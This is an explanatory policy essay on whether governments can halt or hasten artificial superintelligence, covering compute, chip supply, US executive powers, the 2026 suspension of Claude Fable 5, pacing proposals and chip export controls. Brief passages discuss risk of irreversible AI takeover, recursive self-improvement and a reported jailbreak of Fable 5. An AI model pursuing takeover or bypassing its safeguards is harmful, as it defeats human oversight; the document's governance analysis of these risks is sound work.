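# Whether National Leaders Can Halt or Speed Up Artificial Superintelligence, and by How Much

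## What would be halted or hastened, and who controls it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and it does not exist yet. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build systems that exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks. They expect superintelligence to follow as those systems grow stronger. National leaders don't build these systems, but they govern the places where the companies, chip factories and power stations are located, which gives them some influence over whether and when superintelligence arrives. How much influence they have depends first on what the work consists of and who controls each part of it.

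In the United States, "superintelligence" now has a second, official meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, under which federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the two terms for now mean the same thing in law, that the order places no duty on private parties, and that only Congress can change the statutory definition. A modest credit-scoring program can therefore count as "Super Intelligence" in a federal memo. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that scientists already use the word for something far beyond present models, which is how it is used here.

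A leader would halt or hasten frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A halt could leave existing chatbots running. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, includes a draft policy that would make companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. A little progress would continue even then, since companies could stockpile training data and their engineers would keep making existing models cheaper to run. Barnett and Scher consider a broader halt, a worldwide moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier systems, which might have to last decades. Hastening is a looser term that covers anything a government does to add to one of frontier AI's inputs or clear an obstacle to it.

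### What goes into a frontier model

Compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI, is the easiest input to count. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), for every token (a fragment of text) it processes. A model with a trillion parameters trained on twenty trillion tokens thus takes about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers also need compute for further training by trial and error, for the many smaller experiments that show which ideas work, and for serving customers.

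Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Forecasters multiply physical compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. If a company doubles its chips while its researchers halve the compute needed for a given result, its effective compute quadruples. If a government froze the number of chips, algorithmic efficiency would keep growing, though probably more slowly, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

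Those researchers are a small workforce, and models have begun to take over some of their work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent four researchers into Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they reported on 5 November that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, runs very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a summary by the blogger thezvi, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Researchers call the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development recursive self-improvement, and its runaway form an intelligence explosion. If a company can get more research done by running more copies of a model, a government that limits its chips also limits its research workforce.

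AI developers need money for chips and staff. Much of it comes from investors and the profits of older businesses, but a growing share comes from customers. In its August 2026 forecast update, the AI Futures Project found that the leading developer's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI ability. Fifteen points is about a year's progress at the August pace. Better models bring in more revenue, which developers spend on compute for the next models.

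Electricity is the most locally controlled input. A large data centre draws hundreds of megawatts and needs a grid connection, which can take years to obtain. Utilities, regulators, town councils and neighbours all have a say in that. Tom's Hardware cites a poll in which 73% of Americans said they would push back against an AI data centre near them.

### Who holds the inputs

The chips depend on a few companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs the largest share of them, Google and AMD design competing chips, and all three rely on TSMC for manufacturing. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the fast memory that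 sits beside the processor.

Only a handful of companies train frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI lead in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and a few others lead in China. When the White House wanted signatures on a voluntary safety accord in September 2026, it needed six people, the leaders of those five American developers and of Nvidia.

Governments could conceivably control the hardware, though nobody could police every programmer in the world. A lithography machine is the size of a bus, a large data centre is visible from orbit, and each of the main suppliers answers to a government that can refuse it an export licence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how US officials decide which Chinese customers may buy Nvidia's H200 chips. It also describes a less formal kind of leverage over a private company, which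 no statute gives a president. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, and the board said that it did not intend to bring him back. It reinstated him 11 days after he had left, once Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed the directors.

Concentrated supply gives governments only limited control, though. Refusing a licence today affects the chips of coming years but not those already installed. Concentration also helps governments delay development more than speed it up, because they can block a sole supplier in a day, but that supplier would need years to build the factories to double its output.

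Ideas are harder to control than machines. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which governments slow AI down, one commenter argued that limits on giant data centres might fail if researchers stay free to publish. His example was the paper in which Google freely shared the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Another commenter replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Neither offered data, and the 90% figure should not carry much weight, but the disagreement matters. Whoever controls the largest machines controls most of the progress if new methods can only be proven on them, but that control matters much less if a small team can find a far more efficient method on modest hardware.

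### Authority, capacity and agreement

People discussing whether leaders can stop AI often conflate authority, capacity and agreement. Authority is the legal or constitutional power to issue an order. Capacity is the ability to make the order achieve its aim, which takes information, staff, expertise, speed and persistence. Agreement means that other governments accept the same limits.

The AI Futures Project is fairly confident that the US government already has the authority to require American companies to slow frontier development, and that it could do so with little setup time. But some of the project's proposals may need action by Congress, as may creating an agency with the power to compel audits.

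Capacity is the weaker point. To enforce a cap on research compute, the same researchers want auditors inside the companies, with extensive access to check what the chips are doing. The METR report suggests that such access is far off. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and that outside evaluators are admitted at the company's discretion. Officials relying on the public version could not check the central finding about the speed of development at a company they govern. Export controls, which require a licence to sell or give access to listed goods such as advanced AI chips, have shown a similar gap. The US government had the power to restrict sales to China, yet Chinese developers could rent time on restricted chips in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department addressed this loophole only with an interim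 rule on 16 November 2026.

International agreement matters because an American order does not bind Chinese developers, who are only months behind. The parties to an agreement need verification, a way to check that the others are complying. They also face the risk of breakout, in which one party leaves the deal or secretly breaks it and races to develop the forbidden capability. A long halt can also create an overhang, a stock of unused chips or methods that speeds up progress once the halt ends.

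A government can have one of these without the others. Two leaders could agree to a limit that neither has the inspectors to check. Barnett and Scher use the name "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt on demand, and they want governments to build it before any consensus on using it. Building it first is sensible because auditors and monitoring equipment take time to prepare, while political will can appear quickly.

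### The dates a shift is measured against

A timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. A timeline shift is how much earlier or later a capability arrives because of some action. In *AI 2040*, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a shift of ten years. The AI Futures Project offers this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Once a government has acted, nobody can observe when the capability would have arrived otherwise, so that date has to be forecast, and forecasters disagree by years.

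Part of the gap comes from definitions. The AI Futures Project defines a series of milestones. The lowest is the automated coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. At that point, the leading company would rather lay off its human engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, when a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and ASI is more capable still.

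In August the AI Futures Project published a method for estimating when the automated coder will arrive. It defines uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. The date is quite sensitive to these inputs. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, closer to what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, it becomes late 2027. With the 5-month doubling time but a present uplift of only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, it becomes spring 2030.

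METR's report then led the whole group to revise its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario. In August they had judged that real progress was running at 70 to 90% of that scenario's pace. Sceptics object that METR's report leaves out too much for anyone to judge it, and the redactions make that objection hard to answer. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi thinks that timelines should shorten but worries that some people are overreacting.

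Forecasts from before METR's report were less precise. In the August update of the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Three months later, he and his co-authors thought the superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, was likely to arrive in 2027. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher said only that AI smarter than the smartest humans might come in the 2020s or 2030s.

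| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Government restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Later if companies or governments slow down |
| Halstead, in the AI Futures Project's update, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Assumes progress as fast as technically feasible |
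| Barnett and Scher, May 2025 | AI smarter than the smartest humans | Possibly in the 2020s or 2030s | Describes the present course |

The last column matters because a forecast of what will actually happen already includes the forecaster's estimate of the chance of a government halt. Suppose that full speed would bring a milestone in 2030, and that a forecaster sees a one-in-five chance of governments delaying it by ten years. Her average date is then 2032. Adding a ten-year halt to that date would count part of the delay twice.

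The AI Futures Project decided in August that its forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, which leaves out government restraint. Its dates are therefore the more suitable baseline for measuring a halt. They are less useful for measuring a subsidy because, taken literally, a world already moving as fast as is feasible has little left to hasten. The dates are also unstable. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. That change came from new evidence rather than government action, and it is larger than many of the shifts a government might hope to produce.

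## What heads of government can order, and what it takes to carry an order out

Congress has never passed a law written to let a president stop an AI company from training a model. A president who wanted a halt would have to use laws written for wars, embargoes and arms sales, and most of those laws govern what a company sells, to whom, and with what parts. Leaders elsewhere are in a similar position, with many ways to keep a model off the market or a chip out of a country, but few tested ways to stop a company from building a model in its own data centre.

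### The US president

The Defense Production Act of 1950, the law that comes up most often, lets a US president make companies fill government orders ahead of other customers, allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, demand information from industry, and offer loans or purchase guarantees to firms that expand production. These powers are better suited to speeding up AI than to slowing it down. Under an ordinary reading of the Act, a president could direct chips to a favoured developer or help finance a factory that makes them. To stop training, he would have to argue that national defence needs the chips for something else. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military cannot otherwise get enough of it without seriously disrupting supply to civilian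 buyers.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is broader, but it requires a foreign connection. Once a president has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from outside the United States, he can block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. He could cut foreign investors off from a developer, or foreign customers off from American cloud computing. He would have less authority over an American company training a model with American staff in Texas. Government lawyers could point to the company's foreign shareholders, but that argument would be new to the courts.

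Export control law works faster. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence for exports of listed goods, software and technology, and it can do so for a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so an export order can apply inside an American laboratory. Congress also exempted these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge an agency in court.

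The government is also a large customer, and in early 2026 the Trump administration tried to use that position against Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms for what its Claude models should be able to do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The administration ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. In the resulting lawsuit, a federal court in California provisionally blocked the measures in March, then annulled and permanently barred them in late August. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment, denied it due process, and used agency power arbitrarily. The judge called the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish,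 ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

That ruling limits what a president can do to one company he is angry with. It would not obviously protect a company from a safety limit that applied to every developer. The AI Futures Project makes a similar distinction in its pacing proposals. It sees an advantage in limits on computing power because they apply equally to every frontier company, whereas officials who assess each company's risks separately could punish the ones they dislike. It still thinks separate risk assessments would be the better system if done well.

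Courts can also stop a president who acts without authority from Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later because Congress had given him no such power. In frontier AI, an order that lasted two months before a court struck it down would still set the companies back somewhat and give Congress a little time to replace it.

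### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best evidence on presidential power over a frontier model comes from June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to withdraw its new model Claude Fable 5 worldwide for 19 days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The government cited national security authorities and told the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the Commerce Department sent the directive. Anthropic announced the same day that it was complying.

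The US order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic shut off every customer, including Americans, because it could not otherwise be sure of complying. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not asked for a general shutdown. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, attributes the shutdown to the lack of a reliable mechanism for checking nationality. An AI company knows its users' email addresses and payment cards, but these are poor evidence of nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models, and advised developers to consider whether they need ways to check who their users are.

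Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. The company reviewed what it believed was the technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. This turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. In the weeks before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the same safeguards. Anthropic has a product to defend, but if its account is roughly right, the officials who issued the order applied a standard that no model on the market could meet. The company warned that applying this standard across the industry would halt essentially all new frontier releases.

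The government soon relaxed the controls. Anthropic announced the change on 30 June, and customers regained access on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). McCann adds that the models came back with new safeguards and changes to access.

The episode is mixed evidence on whether a president can halt AI. The executive branch used a letter to take one of the world's most capable models off the market within hours, without Congress or a public explanation, and Anthropic obeyed even though it thought the order was mistaken. But the order, as Anthropic described it, concerned access to two finished models and did not stop the company from training the next one. A similar order covering every internal model would, however, keep foreign researchers, who are a large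 part of the staff at American AI laboratories, from their own work.

### Beijing, Brussels and the chip-making states

China's leaders can do more with less legal authority. Since August 2023 companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, and those whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment first. Officials have approved hundreds of services this way. The rules exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so under them a laboratory could train any model it likes. But the Communist Party doesn't depend on these rules. It has committees inside large firms, the state holds small special shares in units of some of them, and no independent court would hear a challenge like Anthropic's. In November 2020 regulators stopped what would have been the largest stock market listing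 up to then, that of Jack Ma's payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin.

Beijing can also decide what its companies buy. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration told large technology firms to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The aim was to favour Chinese chipmakers, but officials could use a similar order to cut off a laboratory's supply of chips if they wanted to stop its work. Chinese leaders are therefore probably better placed than an American president to order a sudden halt at home, provided they know which projects exist.

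Of these powers, only the European Union's was written for general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for such models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. If that doesn't work, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. The strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would take about twelve times that. However, the act does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market. A company in California could respond to a European ban by giving up its European customers and their revenue while continuing its training and research.

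The Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean governments work further up the supply chain, through licences.

| Government | What its companies supply | How it has used its licensing powers |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | Has kept the most advanced machines from China, and since September 2023 has required licences for many of the older generation |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and materials | Since July 2023 has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment |
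| Taiwan | TSMC's chips | In June 2025 put the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC on a list of buyers for whom exporters need a permit |
| South Korea | Memory from Samsung and SK Hynix | Reviews exports of designated "national core technologies", and can stop those that threaten security |

These governments have mostly acted alongside the United States, which also claims authority over foreign products made with American technology. None of them can do much about a model that a company is already training on chips it owns. A small state that acts alone against a company with Chinese ties may also struggle to keep its order in force. In autumn 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers began to run short of parts, and the minister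 suspended his order after about seven weeks.

### Could Washington order a pause now?

The AI Futures Project says Washington could already slow the companies down, with little setup time, through a temporary pause. This is the simplest of its proposals, and it regards the pause as a stopgap. Its other proposals would require much more. Under one, companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they would have to publish. Under another, they could do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Under the most ambitious, licensed assessors would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each company, and the government would keep it below a ceiling.

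The project does not analyze the statute under which a president would order any of this. It mentions the Defense Production Act only once, as a way of controlling the supply of compute. The Fable 5 case supports the project's point about setup time but does not settle the legal question, because Commerce's letter concerned access by foreigners and a pause would restrict research by Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, evidently thinks the present powers are inadequate. In June he wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments, and that Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Fable directive came two days after his essay. Anthropic complained that a power to block should rest on a statutory process that is "transparent,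 fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and a government agency or a licensed outside body would test the model. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

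His speed limit is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled a wait of this length from January 2027, generously assuming that it covered every small improvement. The wait would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about 2 months and top-expert-dominating AI by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of wide distributions.

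Amodei wants the government to have the power to block particular models whose capabilities outpace their safeguards. He calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, because he expects AI to bring benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. He also supports the power to block models, but expects contested judgement calls whatever process Congress sets.

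A few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the essay assigns governments no specific role. Laboratories would agree on the thresholds among themselves and measure them partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Altman and Brockman do not set the first limit or name anyone to check it. They argue for shared standards on the grounds that a laboratory that slows down alone cannot tell whether its rivals are doing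 the same, which is usually an argument for a regulator.

A president could probably get American companies to pause briefly within days. The leaders of two of the main developers have publicly asked for limits of some kind, and Anthropic has shown that it will obey an order before disputing it. Under existing law, keeping the pause in place for a year would be much harder if a company sued. The AI Futures Project is therefore right about the first weeks, but Amodei has the better case about the period after that.

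### From the order to compliance

Officials can't stop work they don't know about. Australia's government learned only in September 2026 that its Medicare portal had been breached in June, and a public health insurance portal is much closer to the state than a private company's research cluster. To learn what happens inside AI laboratories, the government depends largely on what companies choose to show. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that they have not fully kept the promise, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

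In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how outsiders would know, since they never saw the original date and won't see the run begin. It still accepts that the company did move something, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. For now, American securities law may do more than any AI law to make an AI company truthful about its training schedule.

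Governments have their own specialists. Britain gave the predecessor of its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023, and in 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American equivalent, which sits in the Commerce Department and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Those are founding budgets, and both bodies have changed since. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it listed in November 2026. That is about eight thousand times the American sum. Both institutes were built on voluntary agreements with developers, so their staff have mostly tested what companies handed over.

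Even if inspectors get in, they will need a standard to judge by, and no accepted one exists. Anthropic's June proposal took the Federal Aviation Administration as its model. Aviation regulators allow at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour, a figure they can defend with decades of engineering and accident data. For AI, the AI Futures Project offers, as an illustration, a ceiling of roughly 1% risk of irreversible AI takeover per company per month. With three companies at that ceiling, the combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. An assessor who mistook 2% for 1% would miss half the risk of an irreversible takeover, and existing risk reports give no numerical estimate.

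Simpler measures also have problems. Perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes in a Diario TI report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the regulatory framework OpenAI published in June is much more specific about overriding state laws than about measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. Most of what such a regime needs to work does not exist yet, and policymakers would have to build much of it. They have built some of it out of public view, including a new federal process for advanced models, many details of which remain confidential, according to Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026).

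This is a reason to start with a crude order, such as "Serve customers and train nothing." To enforce it, an inspector has to see how a company is using its chips, which is hard, but doesn't have to estimate the probability of disaster. However, the order stops safe work along with dangerous work, so pressure to lift it begins at once.

How early a government can intervene depends on whether its powers cover a model before release. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. A regulator whose powers began at release could not have acted during those four months, even though the company had the model and could have used it in research. The European Commission likewise cannot act on a model that a company keeps off the market. Amodei has asked that the government be able to block internal training and use. For superintelligence, that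 power therefore matters more than the power to block a release.

Legislation is slower still. Under the assumptions Kokotajlo used to forecast when the automated coder would arrive, uplift minus one doubles every five months. If Congress took a year to pass a law, that quantity would grow about fivefold in the meantime. The Commerce Department can issue a letter in an afternoon, so leaders in a hurry will tend to use letters, even though they have the weakest safeguards against error.

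The penalty for ignoring an order depends heavily on the law behind it. Wilfully defying a priority or allocation order under the Defense Production Act carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Criminal violations of export control law carry fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it has not yet taken an enforcement decision under these powers. Only the prison terms, and perhaps the European fine, would do much to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars from trying to reach superintelligence first. The AI Futures Project thinks that harsh penalties, together with interviews and protection for whistleblowers, might be enough to verify how companies use their compute. That seems plausible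 for domestic companies, where hundreds of employees would know about a secret training run and any of them could report it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no penalties. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the arrangement (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Amodei counts the accord as support for embedded evaluators across the industry. It may help make auditors normal, which would be useful groundwork for a law. But a signatory that abandoned it would face only embarrassment and, if the president cared, the president's anger.

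Keeping a policy in place may be harder than starting one. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, along with their safety test results. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. Policy also shifts within a single administration. In 2026 the Trump administration tried to drive Anthropic out of federal business, withdrew the company's best model worldwide, restored it 19 days later, lost to Anthropic in court, and then signed a safety accord with the company.

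Elections can strengthen restraints on AI as well as undo them. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that sweeping Democratic victories in the November midterms had made safety legislation more likely, and that lawmakers were negotiating to attach three chip-export bills to a defence bill that had to pass by year-end. A statute would outlast the officials who wrote it. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states may add to, so that some rules would remain if federal politics later shifted. Leaders who face no elections also change course. China's campaign against its technology companies, which began with Ant Group, was largely over by 2023, when the economy had weakened and officials wanted private investment back.

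Any halt will probably face financial pressure from the first day. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and index funds have been buying them since, so ordinary savers now own part of a frontier developer. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced his six-week delay, so investors don't seem to mind a short pause that the company chooses itself. A president who imposed a long one would reduce the value of his own voters' retirement accounts, and they would know he was responsible.

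## Chip export controls as a test of government action

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's AI by limiting the chips that Chinese companies can buy. No government has made a larger attempt to slow another state's AI, so the policy is the best available evidence on what such an attempt achieves. The controls don't limit how fast American developers can go, so they test only whether one state can slow another.

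### What the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls. A company that wants to sell a listed chip to China applies to BIS for a licence, and officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application. Reviewers refuse nearly every application under a "presumption of denial", but an applicant who meets the conditions has a real chance of approval under case-by-case review.

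BIS lists chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. Nvidia's A100, a standard AI chip in 2022, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The October 2022 rules set the threshold at 4,800, but they covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia stayed below the bandwidth limit by selling otherwise similar chips with slower links, the A800 and later the H800. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, from which it then built R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025.

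BIS closed that gap a year later. It replaced link speed with performance density, roughly TPP divided by chip area, and extended licensing to 43 countries to catch resellers (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400 and very fast memory, which suits it to running finished models. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). In January 2025 it published due diligence procedures for chip factories, after parts made by TSMC turned up in AI processors from Huawei, China's main chip designer.

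The Trump administration then tightened the controls before loosening them. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, and in July it promised to grant them. In December, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the TPP of the H20, to approved Chinese customers and pay 25% of the proceeds to the United States. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

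According to a congressional committee, by 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) lists the main buyers as Tencent (150,000), Alibaba (75,000) and Baidu (43,000). The Pentagon links all three to the Chinese military.

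Trump's decision changed the law, but few of these chips reached China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had delivered none by May, and that a Commerce official described shipments in July as very few. The Chinese government was partly responsible. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia told investors in an August filing that Beijing was restricting the sales. In November Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China.

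### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies can train models on rented chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast episode from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer.

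The rule of 16 November 2026 was written to end this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours to train V3, so 750 similar chips would need about five months for the same job. At 40% of their peak speed, they would need almost 13 years to train the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example. A company under the threshold could therefore train an efficient model like those of late 2024, but not a frontier model of 2026, in a practical time.

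The rule also covers chips already installed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that data centres already renting significant computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If a data centre won't identify its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American and the supplier files monthly reports.

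WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over cloud access, but Congress has not passed the bill. A data centre operator could reasonably argue in court that BIS would not have sought a new law if the old one were enough. Even if the rule survives, it came at least 22 months after analysts were publicly discussing the loophole.

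### Enforcement

BIS is small for this task. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 staff and a budget of about $191 million to oversee American exports of everything from machine tools to encryption software. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist noted that the bureau had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region through which many diverted chips pass.

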